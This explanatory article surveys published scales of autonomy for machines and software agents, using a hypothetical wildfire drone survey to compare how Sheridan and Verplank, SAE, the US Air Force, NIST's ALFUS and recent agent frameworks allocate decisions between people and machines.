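# Levels of autonomy in hierarchical multi-agent systems and systems of systems

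## What does it mean for one part of a layered system to be autonomous?

A hierarchical multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs arranged in layers, with higher layers setting goals or limits for those below. Engineers took up such designs formally in the 1960s and 1970s because, according to IEEE's *Hierarchical Systems*, using a single controller for everything became intractable as systems grew. Mihajlo Mesarovic, D. Macko and Yasuhiko Takahara formalised the approach mathematically in 1970. Their method, according to IEEE's *Multilevel systems*, divides a large control problem into smaller ones, gives each its own controller and uses coordination signals to preserve the links between them. Power grids work this way, handling market clearing, transmission scheduling and local voltage regulation at separate levels and speeds. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes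 a software version for supply chains, in which a program called an orchestrator splits a broad objective into parts and assigns them to specialised agents. A system of systems is a looser arrangement whose components have their own managers and can work independently of the whole.

In all of these, designers must choose which decisions each part may make for itself. This is usually called autonomy, but the term is used loosely. Adam Elkus complains in *Secret Agent Man*, published in War on the Rocks, that it can denote anything from a thermostat to an advanced mobile robot.

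### A wildfire survey

Suppose a fire service uses twelve drones to make a current map of a wildfire. One human operator sits at the command post, where a program called the mission planner works out how to cover the ground. Below the planner, three programs called team leaders each direct four drones. Orders go down the chain, and pictures, positions and battery readings come back up.

An agent is a machine or program that chooses actions toward a goal from what it observes. The planner, the leaders and the drones are agents. The operator is a person who takes part in the decisions but is not counted as an agent. Computer scientists have never defined the term very strictly. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, reviews two well-known definitions, one by Jennings and Wooldridge and one by Franklin and Graesser. A thermostat meets both, while a payroll program fails Franklin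 and Graesser's. Counting a thermostat as an agent does little harm, since it is simply an agent with one decision to make.

A layer is a set of agents at the same height in the chain. The survey has three layers of machines (planner, leaders, drones) with the operator above them. A supervisor's span of control is the number of subordinates it directs, which is three for the planner and four for each leader.

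Decision authority is the right to settle a given question so that other parts of the system act on the answer. If the planner has authority over how the teams divide the ground, a team leader flies the sector it receives, even if it calculated that a different split would be better. A drone that reports thick smoke may cause the planner to redraw every sector, but this is influence rather than authority, because the planner still decides how to divide the ground.

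### Autonomy and three things people mistake for it

Autonomy is the range of decisions an agent is both permitted and equipped to make without another party's instruction or approval. An agent is equipped to make a decision if it has the sensors, software and controls to choose and to carry out the choice, even if it might choose badly. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) find a similar double meaning in everyday speech, where "autonomy" covers both self-directedness (freedom from outside control) and self-sufficiency (the ability to take care of oneself).

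Automation is the performance of a fixed task without a person. The payroll program is automated because it runs every month unattended and has no choice to make, and so is a drone camera that takes a picture every two seconds. Elkus points out that a naive observer will call even a simple control loop or a hand-written script autonomous, so long as no human interferes while it runs. Yet many people, he adds, would regard the small bots that their owners leave running on the internet as mere automation. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reports a stricter distinction by Shrestha, in which autonomous AI makes its own decisions and learns from its environment, while automated AI only follows its design. Requiring learning seems too strict here, because a drone that picks its route with an algorithm that never changes still makes a decision that a team leader could have made instead.

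Part of a system can be capable, meaning able to decide well, and still have almost no autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which had advanced abilities to act alone. NASA had a large team of engineers micromanage them because a mistake would have been very costly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues more generally that a software agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. An agent with excellent benchmark scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

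The opposite error, which Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust, is to let a machine decide freely in conditions it cannot handle. Suppose the fire service lets a drone choose its own path through smoke, although its obstacle sensor works only in clear air. The drone has autonomy over its path but almost no ability to choose a safe one. This is not automation either, because nothing about the drone's task is fixed.

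Responsibility means answering for the result. If that drone hits a helicopter, the head of the fire service may have to answer for it, even though she didn't choose the route and could not have flown the drone herself. Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people bear responsibility for consequences. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) assigns responsibility according to whether the agent acts under a mandate, an authorisation that some party can revoke. While a mandate is in force, the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, is answerable. If nobody holds a mandate, the agent's current owner is responsible. The principal and the owner can be different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent on a customer's mandate. The customer can then withdraw the agent's authority to act, and the vendor can switch the agent off.

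### Autonomous from whom, and about what?

Castelfranchi argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relation. In his later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), one party is autonomous from another, in a given context, with regard to a given goal or action. The core of this relation can be written as a triplet (X, Y, B), meaning the autonomy of agent X from agent Y about goal B, which Sanchis credits to Castelfranchi and his co-author Falcone. The question "Is this drone autonomous?" therefore can't be answered without specifying the other party and the goal or action.

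Filling in the triplet for one drone gives several answers at once. The drone is autonomous from its team leader about dodging a tree, but not about which strip of forest to photograph. If the leader also dictates the route and the operator never looks at routes, the drone flies its route without human instruction but still has no say in it. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise such a drone as operating without human control, but a buyer would be wrong to conclude that it makes its own choices.

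The supervising party therefore need not be a person. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request for an agent's services, human or AI. In their example, a chatbot takes a medical question from a person and passes it to a specialised medical agent, so the chatbot serves one user and is itself a user of the other agent. Each team leader in the survey also has both roles.

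A group's autonomy does not pass down to its members. A team of four drones may be free to choose its routes without the planner, while no drone may choose its own because the leader chooses them all. Similarly, Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous, depends heavily on his teammates, and the team depends on the wider mission. However, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, observe that acting within an organisation reduces an agent's autonomy but may also supply powers and resources that increase it. A drone that receives its neighbours' positions through the leader gives up some freedom of movement, but it can safely choose paths through crowded air that it would otherwise have to avoid.

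Not everyone accepts the relational view. Luck and d'Inverno, whose theory Sanchis summarises, treat autonomy as all-or-nothing. An agent is autonomous if it generates its own goals from its own motivations. Ferreira's distinction is also binary, but an agent is autonomous if no one holds a mandate over it and delegated if someone does. By that test, none of the sixteen machines in the survey is ever autonomous, because the fire service can revoke the authority of every one. The test is useful for finding out who must answer for the damage, but it is of little use for allocating decisions because it puts a drone that steers around trees unaided in the same category as one that needs approval for each turn.

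### Choosing goals and choosing means

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what an autonomous agent must choose. Castelfranchi separates executive autonomy, the freedom to choose how to reach a goal, from motivational autonomy, having goals of one's own. The drones need only executive autonomy. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the two kinds weak and strong autonomy, and associates the weak kind with engineers and the strong kind with philosophers, above all Kant, for whom autonomy meant that a moral agent gives itself its own law.

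In a layered system, however, what counts as a goal depends on the layer. The operator's goal is a map of the fire front by six o'clock, and the planner's means to it is to divide the front into three sectors. Covering the northern sector is then one team leader's goal, and the leader's means is to divide the sector into four strips. Covering each strip becomes a drone's goal, and the drone's means is a flight path. The leader therefore sets goals for its drones but does not set its own.

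Interpreting an instruction also blurs the line between goals and means. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* has a five-level scheme in which the human always owns the goal, and only the point where the agent takes primary responsibility changes. The agent takes over at execution on the lowest level, at forming the tasks on the second, at breaking down the goal on the third, and at interpreting the goal on the top two. That last step is a large one because an instruction like "Map the fire" could mean its perimeter, its hottest points or the houses in its path. A planner that picks one of these has partly chosen the goal, even if the human formally owns it.

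Whoever owns a goal must also be able to change it after launch. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists four conditions for being in control, including the ability to set and reset goals. An operator who could choose the area in the morning but not change it when the wind turned would fail that condition. Another condition is that subsystems pursue aligned goals. This is harder than it sounds, because machines also have goals that nobody assigned for the day's task. Castelfranchi lists designed-in motives and adopted orders as separate origins of goals. For example, a drone may be designed to keep a battery reserve and be ordered by its leader to cover a strip of forest. If the battery runs low before the strip is finished, the two goals conflict, and the system needs a rule for which takes priority.

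### Three things called hierarchy

"Hierarchy" is almost as overworked a word as "autonomy", and engineers use it for three different structures.

One kind of layered system is a set of levels of abstraction inside a single machine. A drone's software may have a slow part that selects waypoints, a faster part that plans a path between them, and a very fast part that adjusts the motors. IEEE describes a standard industrial example, cascade control, in which a slow outer loop regulates a product's quality by changing the target of a fast inner loop that controls a flow. The outer loop directs the inner one, but both belong to one controller designed as a whole.

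Another relation is command between agents. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls this formal hierarchy, in which a system has a boss and subordinate subsystems, and each subsystem's own boss answers directly to the boss above. The operator, planner, leaders and drones in the survey form such a hierarchy. Simon cautions that in human organisations the formal hierarchy "exists only on paper", because the real organisation has many links besides the lines of authority. The survey would also have such links if, for instance, drones from neighbouring teams exchanged positions directly to avoid a collision at the edge of a sector.

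Simon prefers to use "hierarchy" to mean the containment of parts in wholes. Twelve drones make up three teams, the teams make up a fleet, and each drone contains a camera and a battery. No part need give orders to any other. Simon's parable of two watchmakers shows an advantage of this structure that doesn't depend on command. Tempus and Hora both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one run, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts and then joins those together. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Hora completes a given sub-assembly on about nine attempts in ten (0.99<sup>10</sup>), while Tempus completes a watch on about 44 attempts in a million (0.99<sup>1000</sup>). After accounting for the work each man loses per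 interruption and the 111 assemblies Hora needs per watch, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long. This is a strong argument for building things out of stable parts, but it doesn't support the claim that one part must command the others, and citing Simon in favour of a chain of command confuses two meanings of "hierarchy".

Containment and command are easy to confuse because some systems are hierarchies in both senses. An army is the usual example. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) notes that its higher ranks give orders to its lower ranks, while the army as a whole also consists of units within units. *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) distinguishes the two by their units of measurement, which differ between levels in containment, as with an army and a soldier, but stay the same from top to bottom in military command. A team leader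 in the survey commands four drones but does not consist of them.

Command between agents matters most for the division of authority, because two agents can reach different answers to the same question and one of them has to prevail. Containment becomes important when the parts have their own owners.

### Six decisions

The survey involves at least six decisions that a designer must assign to somebody. Each decision has a natural candidate, but there is also a reason to hesitate before choosing it.

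| Decision | Natural candidate | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Which area to survey | Operator | The planner may receive news of a change in the wind sooner |
| How to divide the area among teams | Planner | Each leader has fresher data on its own drones |
| Which route a drone flies | Team leader | The drone's camera shows the smoke ahead |
| How to avoid an obstacle | Drone | A swerve may lead into a neighbour's path |
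| When to return on low battery | Drone | The leader may know that one more minute would complete the map |
| Whether to abandon the mission | Operator | The radio link may fail when the question arises |

Obstacle avoidance is the easiest decision to assign, because a drone about to hit a tree has no time to wait for instructions. The area to survey is nearly as easy, since it depends on what the fire service wants the map for. Routes are harder, because the drone has the better view of what lies directly ahead of it, while the leader can better see the other three drones. Neither has all the information needed to choose a good route.

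The last two decisions are connected. Suppose each drone may return on its own authority when its battery runs low, but only the operator may abandon the mission. A strong headwind then drains all the batteries faster than the planner expected, and nine of the twelve drones turn for home within a few minutes. Each drone has acted within its authority, but together they have ended the survey without the operator deciding to end it.

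## What do the published scales of autonomy levels measure?

A designer who has assigned the six decisions in the wildfire survey may want a short way to state how much a drone decides. Engineers have published many numbered scales for this purpose, but the same number can mean very different things on different scales. At level 5 of the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a machine waits for a person's approval before it acts. At level 5 of the US Air Force's scale, a drone coordinates with other aircraft. At level 5 of the scale by Feng and colleagues, a software agent's user can intervene only with an emergency off-switch.

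### Dividing a decision between a person and a computer

Sheridan and Verplank studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially the arms and sensors that operators use to find objects and recover them. They were interested in how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. Their levels divide a single decision between a person and a computer. The wording that most people cite comes from a later summary by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In outline, it runs as follows:

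1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
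9. The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Suppose the mission planner in the survey has worked out how to divide the forest among the three teams. At level 4 it displays one division, and the operator can draw another. At level 5 it sends out the sectors once the operator approves them, and at level 6 it sends them after, say, thirty seconds unless the operator objects. From level 7 upwards the operator cannot stop the planner beforehand. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards, so the planner has the same authority over the sectors at all three, and the only decision it gains from level 7 to level 9 is whether to report.

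The ten levels mainly concern choosing and acting, but a computer can also help a person see and understand a situation. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore grade four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The planner might collect wind readings and drone positions without any help and forecast the fire's spread almost as independently. It might then only suggest how to divide the forest, but transmit the orders automatically once the operator agrees. Its grade consists of four values, since a single number would not show that the operator still makes the decision.

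Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model for designers choosing which functions to automate and how far. They argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer should first check how it affects the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The designer should then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. As an example of complacency, an operator who has approved forty sensible sector plans in a row may stop reading them, and a planner at level 5 would then operate much like one at level 7.

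The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) standard J3016 grades road vehicles from 0 to 5 by who drives and who must be ready to take over. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that at levels 0 to 2 a person is driving and must supervise, even if the car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead. From level 3 up, the car drives. The person in a level 3 car must take over when the car requests it, whereas a level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop. A level 4 car may still work only in certain places or weather, and level 5 removes those limits. A shuttle that drives itself around one campus can therefore be at level 4, above a level 3 car that can drive itself on every motorway in the country.

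SAE's levels specify who must watch the road, so regulators can attach duties to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that a level 2 vehicle needs less rigorous validation than a level 4 vehicle, and argues for similar levels for software agents.

### Grading what a drone can do

Military planners, by contrast, wanted a scale to chart technical progress. The US Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) covered the development and use of military drones over the following 25 years. The Air Force Research Laboratory had drawn up autonomous control levels that suited such plans, and one of its engineers, Bruce Clough, described them in detail in 2002.

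In the version the Pentagon's roadmaps used, a person guides a level 1 aircraft remotely. A level 2 aircraft diagnoses its own condition in flight, a level 3 aircraft adapts to failures and changing flight conditions, and a level 4 aircraft replans its route on board. An ordinary autopilot would not reach level 4, because it can't reroute around a thunderstorm. From level 5 on, the scale describes groups of aircraft. A group coordinates at level 5, replans its tactics at level 6, and pursues tactical goals at level 7. Level 8 adds distributed control, level 9 adds strategic goals for the group, and the top level is fully autonomous swarms.

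A drone that always flies alone can't rise above level 4 on this scale, however good its judgement, while four mediocre drones might reach level 5 by keeping out of each other's way. Human approval has little effect on the rating after the first level, so a group could replan its tactics at level 6 while an operator checked every new plan before the aircraft followed it. The scale also places distributed control near the top, which treats the absence of a central controller as an advance. This may be reasonable for aircraft whose radio links an enemy is likely to jam, but it is not obviously right for a wildfire survey.

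The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to separate these matters. Its working group on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) began in 2003 with practitioners from more than twenty government organisations, and held 17 workshops before publishing its framework. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme was an early partner because it had to write requirements for a large family of planned robots. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) illustrates the group's main idea with a washing machine. The machine runs a whole cycle without human help, yet nobody would call it highly autonomous, because washing is a simple task and the drum is a simple environment.

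ALFUS therefore has three axes:

- Human independence covers matters such as the share of mission time in which an operator intervenes and the share of the plan that people prepare. It also covers the kind of instruction the operator gives, which may be anything from a whole mission down to the movement of a single motor.
- Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks, the amount of collaboration and planning, and how well the machine must understand its situation.
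- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and how fast they change.

One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would serve its task. In a flat, empty field, every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only one path in twenty leads through the trees, the ratio is 20, and if no path does, it is infinite. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through, so Huang and colleagues add a separate grade for how tight the fit is.

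To score a mission, evaluators break it into small tasks, grade each task on every metric and average the grades up to the mission level. The arithmetic in the published example is questionable. A vehicle moving to a standoff position scores 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2, for a composite of (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the total weight of 2.2 and give about 7.1. By the published method, a vehicle with 10 on both metrics would score 11, above the intended maximum of 10. Huang and colleagues leave the general choice of weights open and provisionally allow only zero and one, so the problem may never have affected a real evaluation.

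A vehicle with poor perception can't carry out a sophisticated tactical mission, so in such cases Huang and colleagues recommend using the lower of those two scores rather than their average. Workshop participants generally thought that a single number for all three axes would be too simple. For example, scores of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and independence all add up to 15, but they describe machines suited to quite different jobs. The group eventually renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability", and kept "autonomy level" for the axis of human independence.

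*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) comes closer to measuring competence alone. It defines the level of autonomy as a measure of the goals a system can achieve by itself, multiplied by a measure of the uncertainties under which it can achieve them. An airport train on fixed rails scores low, even though it has no driver, because it faces little uncertainty. A car that crosses a city unaided scores much higher because it has to cope with pedestrians, other drivers and the weather. The method it uses, whether clever software or simple feedback, doesn't affect the score. The formula specifies what should count, but it gives a usable number only if somebody first decides how to measure the goals and uncertainties.

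### Scales for agents built on language models

*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) grades systems in which several language-model agents divide up a user's request. Its three autonomy levels are static, adaptive and self-organising. It also has three levels of alignment, which describe how the system stays true to its users' aims. At the lowest level, the designers build in the constraints. At the middle level, the user sets preferences beforehand, and at the highest, the user can also steer the system while it runs. The two scales give nine combinations, from rule-driven automation (lowest on both) to user-responsive autonomy (highest on both).

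On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine gains autonomy only as the person gives up control. Händler allows the machine's autonomy and the person's control to increase together. For example, a self-organising mission planner could form and dissolve teams on its own and still adjust to the operator's comments throughout the flight.

Händler also grades the parts of a system separately. The scheme covers twelve aspects under four headings: how the system manages tasks, which agents it contains, how they collaborate, and how they use tools and data. Each aspect has nine combinations, making 108 possible entries. For example, a system might let its agents organise their own collaboration but use a fixed rule to determine which databases they may open. Händler used the scheme to compare seven systems, including AutoGPT and MetaGPT. It is the only scale here that grades the internal organisation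 of a group of software agents in any detail, but it doesn't measure whether the group does its job well.

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with one request to one agent for a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when the user wants it to.
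- Level 2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan that the user can edit, the two share out the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and seeks the user's advice. The user can comment, pause the work or request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it can't proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password or consent to a consequential step.
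- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity log and shut the agent down.

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because agents at both levels consult the user. When writing up results, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format itself and only asks the user to confirm it.

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate. They think certificates would also help developers combine agents. If every agent in a system were at level 1, they would all wait for someone to assign tasks. A system of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it or find its faults.

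Their proposed test is harder to reconcile with their view that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks without any help, then increases the user's involvement in stages until the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The grade depends on the least involvement at which the agent reaches that threshold. An agent that could finish alone but is designed to consult its user might get the same grade as one that consults because it is stuck. A better language model could also raise an agent's grade even if its rules about consultation stayed the same.

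The 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues explicitly associates higher levels of autonomy with progress towards more general and capable AI, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. Morris and colleagues name their levels after the role of the AI, so the levels can be confused with those of Feng and colleagues. "Consultant" is level 2 for Morris and colleagues, where it means an AI that gives substantial help when a person calls on it, but level 3 for Feng and colleagues, where it means a person whom the AI consults.

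The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts the agents that organisations build for themselves by risk, adopts all five of Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. Its description of level 5 allows the user only to monitor the agent and does not mention the off-switch. An organisation that relied on that description could approve an agent that nobody could stop.

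Other recent work adapts older ideas to particular industries. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines levels AL0 to AL4 by how four kinds of authority pass from people to AI, and matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* replaces fixed classes with a continuous score for each task, based on how the agent and its user delegate, consult and collaborate. The score can track an agent's autonomy from development to retirement.

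*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* also offers some evidence that autonomy differs from performance. Its experiment used the beer distribution game, a simulation in which the companies in a supply chain order stock from one another. Higher autonomy scores were only weakly related to costs. They were associated with better results for companies nearer the factory and worse results for those nearer the customer. A single simulated game isn't conclusive, but if the scores simply measured competence, high scores should have helped at both ends of the chain.

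### One drone on three scales

During a one-hour flight by one drone from the northern team, the operator chooses the survey area and spends twelve minutes at the controls, mostly instructing the planner. The team leader sends the drone a route. The drone follows it, avoids obstacles without requesting approval and heads home when its battery runs low. It reports these actions to the leader, and the operator can look them up but is not notified.

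| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 8 of 10 | The operator learns of routes and swerves only on request |
| Air Force control levels | 3 of 10 | The drone adapts to flight conditions but does not replan its route |
| ALFUS, human independence | 7 of 10 | The operator is active for 20% of the flight |
| ALFUS, mission complexity | about 3 of 10 | The drone handles a single vehicle's task, with little planning |
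| ALFUS, environmental complexity | about 6 of 10 | Wind and smoke change quickly, but there is no adversary |

Some of these grades involve judgement. The ALFUS group describes only levels 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10 on each axis, and leaves users to fill in the rest. Even the percentage used to grade human independence depends on whether the operator's time is counted for all the drones together or for each one. The operator is active for twelve minutes in sixty, or 20% of the mission, which falls within the 6% to 35% range for level 7. If each of the twelve drones accounts for one of those minutes, the share falls below 2% and the grade rises to 8 or 9.

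The widest gap, between the 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the 3 on the Air Force's, arises because the team leader chooses the route. From the operator's point of view, a machine chose the route without asking, and it hardly matters which machine. The Air Force's levels depend on what the aircraft itself can work out, and this drone can't work out a route. If an engineer moved the route-planning software from the leader to the drone, the Air Force grade would rise to at least 4, while Sheridan and Verplank's would stay at 8. If the operator began approving every route, Sheridan and Verplank's grade for that decision would fall to 5, and the Air Force grade would not change.

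The answer also changes if the team leader takes the person's place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They did not design it for this, although Feng and colleagues' scale allows the same substitution, because they count other AI agents as users. The drone always reports a swerve to its leader, so obstacle avoidance is at level 7. The leader alone decides the route, so the drone is at level 1 there. On the same flight, the drone is therefore near the top of the scale in relation to the operator and at the bottom in relation to its team leader.

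### What each scale measures

In the table below, competence means what a machine can do by itself, and task difficulty means how hard its mission and surroundings are.

| Scale | Human involvement | Competence | Task difficulty | Group organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Yes, for one decision at a time | No | No | No |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Yes, for each of four functions | No | No | No |
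| SAE J3016 | Yes | Partly, since the car must drive unaided at higher levels | Partly, through limits on where it can drive | No |
| Air Force control levels | Only at the lowest level | Yes | No | Yes, from level 5 |
| ALFUS (Huang and colleagues) | Yes, on its own axis | Partly, through the missions a machine can perform | Yes, on two axes | Partly, through collaboration within a mission |
| Antsaklis | Only as outside help the system does without | Yes | Yes, as uncertainty | No |
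| Händler | Yes, as alignment | No | No | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | Yes | Partly, through the link to general AI | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, and the user may be an AI | Only in the proposed test | No | No |
| *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* | Yes, for each task | No | No | No |

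## Can a single level describe a whole hierarchy?

A buyer who wanted one grade for the entire wildfire survey would have to combine the grades of sixteen machines. In two possible designs, the planner and the team leaders run on computers at the command post. Each layer's grade on Sheridan and Verplank's scale depends on how much it decides without the layer directly above it.

| Layer | Free-drone design | Free-planner design |
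|---|---|---|
| Planner | 5: the operator must approve every plan | 9: it divides the ground and chooses whether to tell the operator |
| Team leaders | 7: they assign strips, then report | 7: they assign strips, then report |
| Drones | 9: each picks its own path and chooses what to report | 5: each proposes every leg of its flight and waits for approval |

In both designs, the average over the three layers is 7 and the lowest grade is 5. The average over the sixteen machines is about 8.4 for the free-drone design and 5.6 for the other, but these averages differ only because there are twelve drones and one planner.

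If the radio link between the command post and the drones fails, the free drones finish photographing their strips and fly home with the pictures. In the free-planner design, each drone stops at the end of its approved leg and hovers, while the planner keeps dividing the ground among drones that no longer receive its orders. If the operator loses contact with the command post instead, the free planner carries on, but the free drones run out of work once they finish the last plan she approved. A fire service would want to know about this difference before buying either system, but the overall grade doesn't show it.

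### The case against levels

The best-known criticism of autonomy levels came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of autonomy levels and recommended that the Department of Defense abandon the idea. Researchers who study teamwork between people and machines had already made a similar case.

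One argument against the levels is that engineers have stretched them far beyond their original purpose. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that Sheridan and Verplank's table covered only "a single elemental decisive step". A mission involves many steps, often at the same time. The Defense Science Board notes that each function can have its own division between person and computer, so a system can be at several levels at once. This is hard to dispute and is enough to rule out a single grade for the survey, but it does not rule out a separate grade for each function, which Parasuraman and colleagues had already proposed.

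The grade also depends on how large a task the evaluator considers. Johnson and colleagues cite the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military competition for driverless cars. Some cars could follow the road but couldn't deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous if the task was to complete the course, and fully autonomous if it was to follow an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. This is a particular problem in a hierarchy, where each layer assigns smaller tasks to the one below, so a drone whose only task is to hold its altitude could get the top grade.

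A more debatable objection is that the levels are not in a proper order. Suppose the planner finds two hundred ways to divide the forest and shows the operator three. This is level 3, near the bottom of the scale, because the operator makes the choice. But Johnson and colleagues argue that whoever filters the options may hold the real power if the other party cannot discover the rest. The objection is strong against the lower levels, which concern the supply of options, but weaker in the middle of the scale. A planner that needs approval clearly has less authority than one that faces only a veto, and a planner that nobody can stop has more than either.

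The critics' deepest objection is that levels describe how independent a machine is, when most of the difficulty lies in how the parties depend on one another. Johnson and colleagues propose listing these dependencies for each step. When a plan needs approval, for example, the operator needs the planner's reasons and confidence to judge it, and the planner needs her decision and any limits she wants to set. Some dependencies are hard, meaning that the work stops without them, and others are soft, such as a warning or a message that a task is running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that soft dependencies separate great teams from good ones, but they offer this as an observation rather than a measured result.

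The method can reveal drawbacks that a level does not show. If the planner starts selecting plans without waiting for the operator's request, its level goes up. The list of dependencies shows that the operator has also lost a means of directing the choice and can no longer see the alternatives.

Bradshaw and colleagues list levels of autonomy as the second of their seven "deadly myths". Another myth is that a fully autonomous machine no longer needs to collaborate with people. They reply that few things are more troublesome to a busy team than a colleague who performs tasks perfectly alone but can't coordinate with anyone. The last myth is that full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

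The Defense Science Board also argues that the armed services turned the levels into a series of technical milestones, and so built clever functions into vehicles while neglecting the people who worked with them. It says this led to brittle designs and a need for extra staff. It reports that the military had expected to keep about 20 drone patrols going but came to demand 85, around the clock, and that a single combat air patrol often needed 170 people to support it. These figures show that unmanned aircraft can require a great many people. They are weaker evidence against levels, because the growth in demand would have strained the crews whatever scale the designers had used.

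Bradshaw and colleagues stress that the task force was unanimous. However, its verdict is not independent support for theirs, because David Woods co-wrote *The Seven Deadly Myths* and is listed as a task force member in the briefing slides by Murphy and Shields (2012), *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*.

### What the Defense Science Board proposed instead

The task force's replacement is a framework for examining a design from three sides, with no grade at the end.

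One side of the framework is the cognitive echelon, the level of command at which someone has to think about a problem. Pilots and sensor operators deal with a vehicle's movement, instruments and condition. Section leaders plan missions and coordinate several vehicles, and mission commanders assess the whole situation and prepare for contingencies. At each echelon, designers decide which functions to give to a person, a computer or both. The survey's drones, team leaders and planner correspond roughly to these three echelons, so the framework would immediately show that the free-drone design automates the bottom echelon and the free-planner design automates the top one.

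The mission timeline splits the work into initiation, implementation and termination, because the best division of functions may change between phases. A drone might take off by itself, follow a person's instructions over the fire and land by itself. The Defense Science Board estimates that letting the Predator, a large military drone, take off and land by itself could cut its operating costs by 30%. Assigning a single level of autonomy to the whole flight would make this saving easy to miss.

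The remaining side is a set of five trade-offs, shown here with examples from the survey:

- **Optimal performance against resilience.** Routes that use every minute of battery in calm air leave nothing for a headwind.
- **Efficiency against thoroughness.** A planner that seldom rechecks the wind saves computing time, but may keep drones over ground the fire has already left.
- **Centralised against distributed action.** Drones that act separately can respond to local conditions but need more coordination.
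- **Local against global views.** Twelve close-up videos may show every burning tree and still hide the shape of the fire.
- **Short-term against long-term goals.** Finishing one strip now may cost the battery charge needed for a more important strip later.

The Defense Science Board, discussing the balance between local and global views, reports that the Predator's growing output of data required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. Making the aircraft fly more autonomously would not have solved this problem.

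The framework is a good checklist, but it mostly divides functions between people and computers. In the survey, much of the authority passes from one computer to another. A designer could assign route planning to "the computer" without deciding whether the team leader or the drone does it.

### What levels are still good for

Researchers who study how people work with automation debated levels of automation in 2018. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened a special journal issue on the subject with a paper about the assumptions behind such frameworks. Kaber questioned how well experiments supported the levels and how much the levels helped designers.

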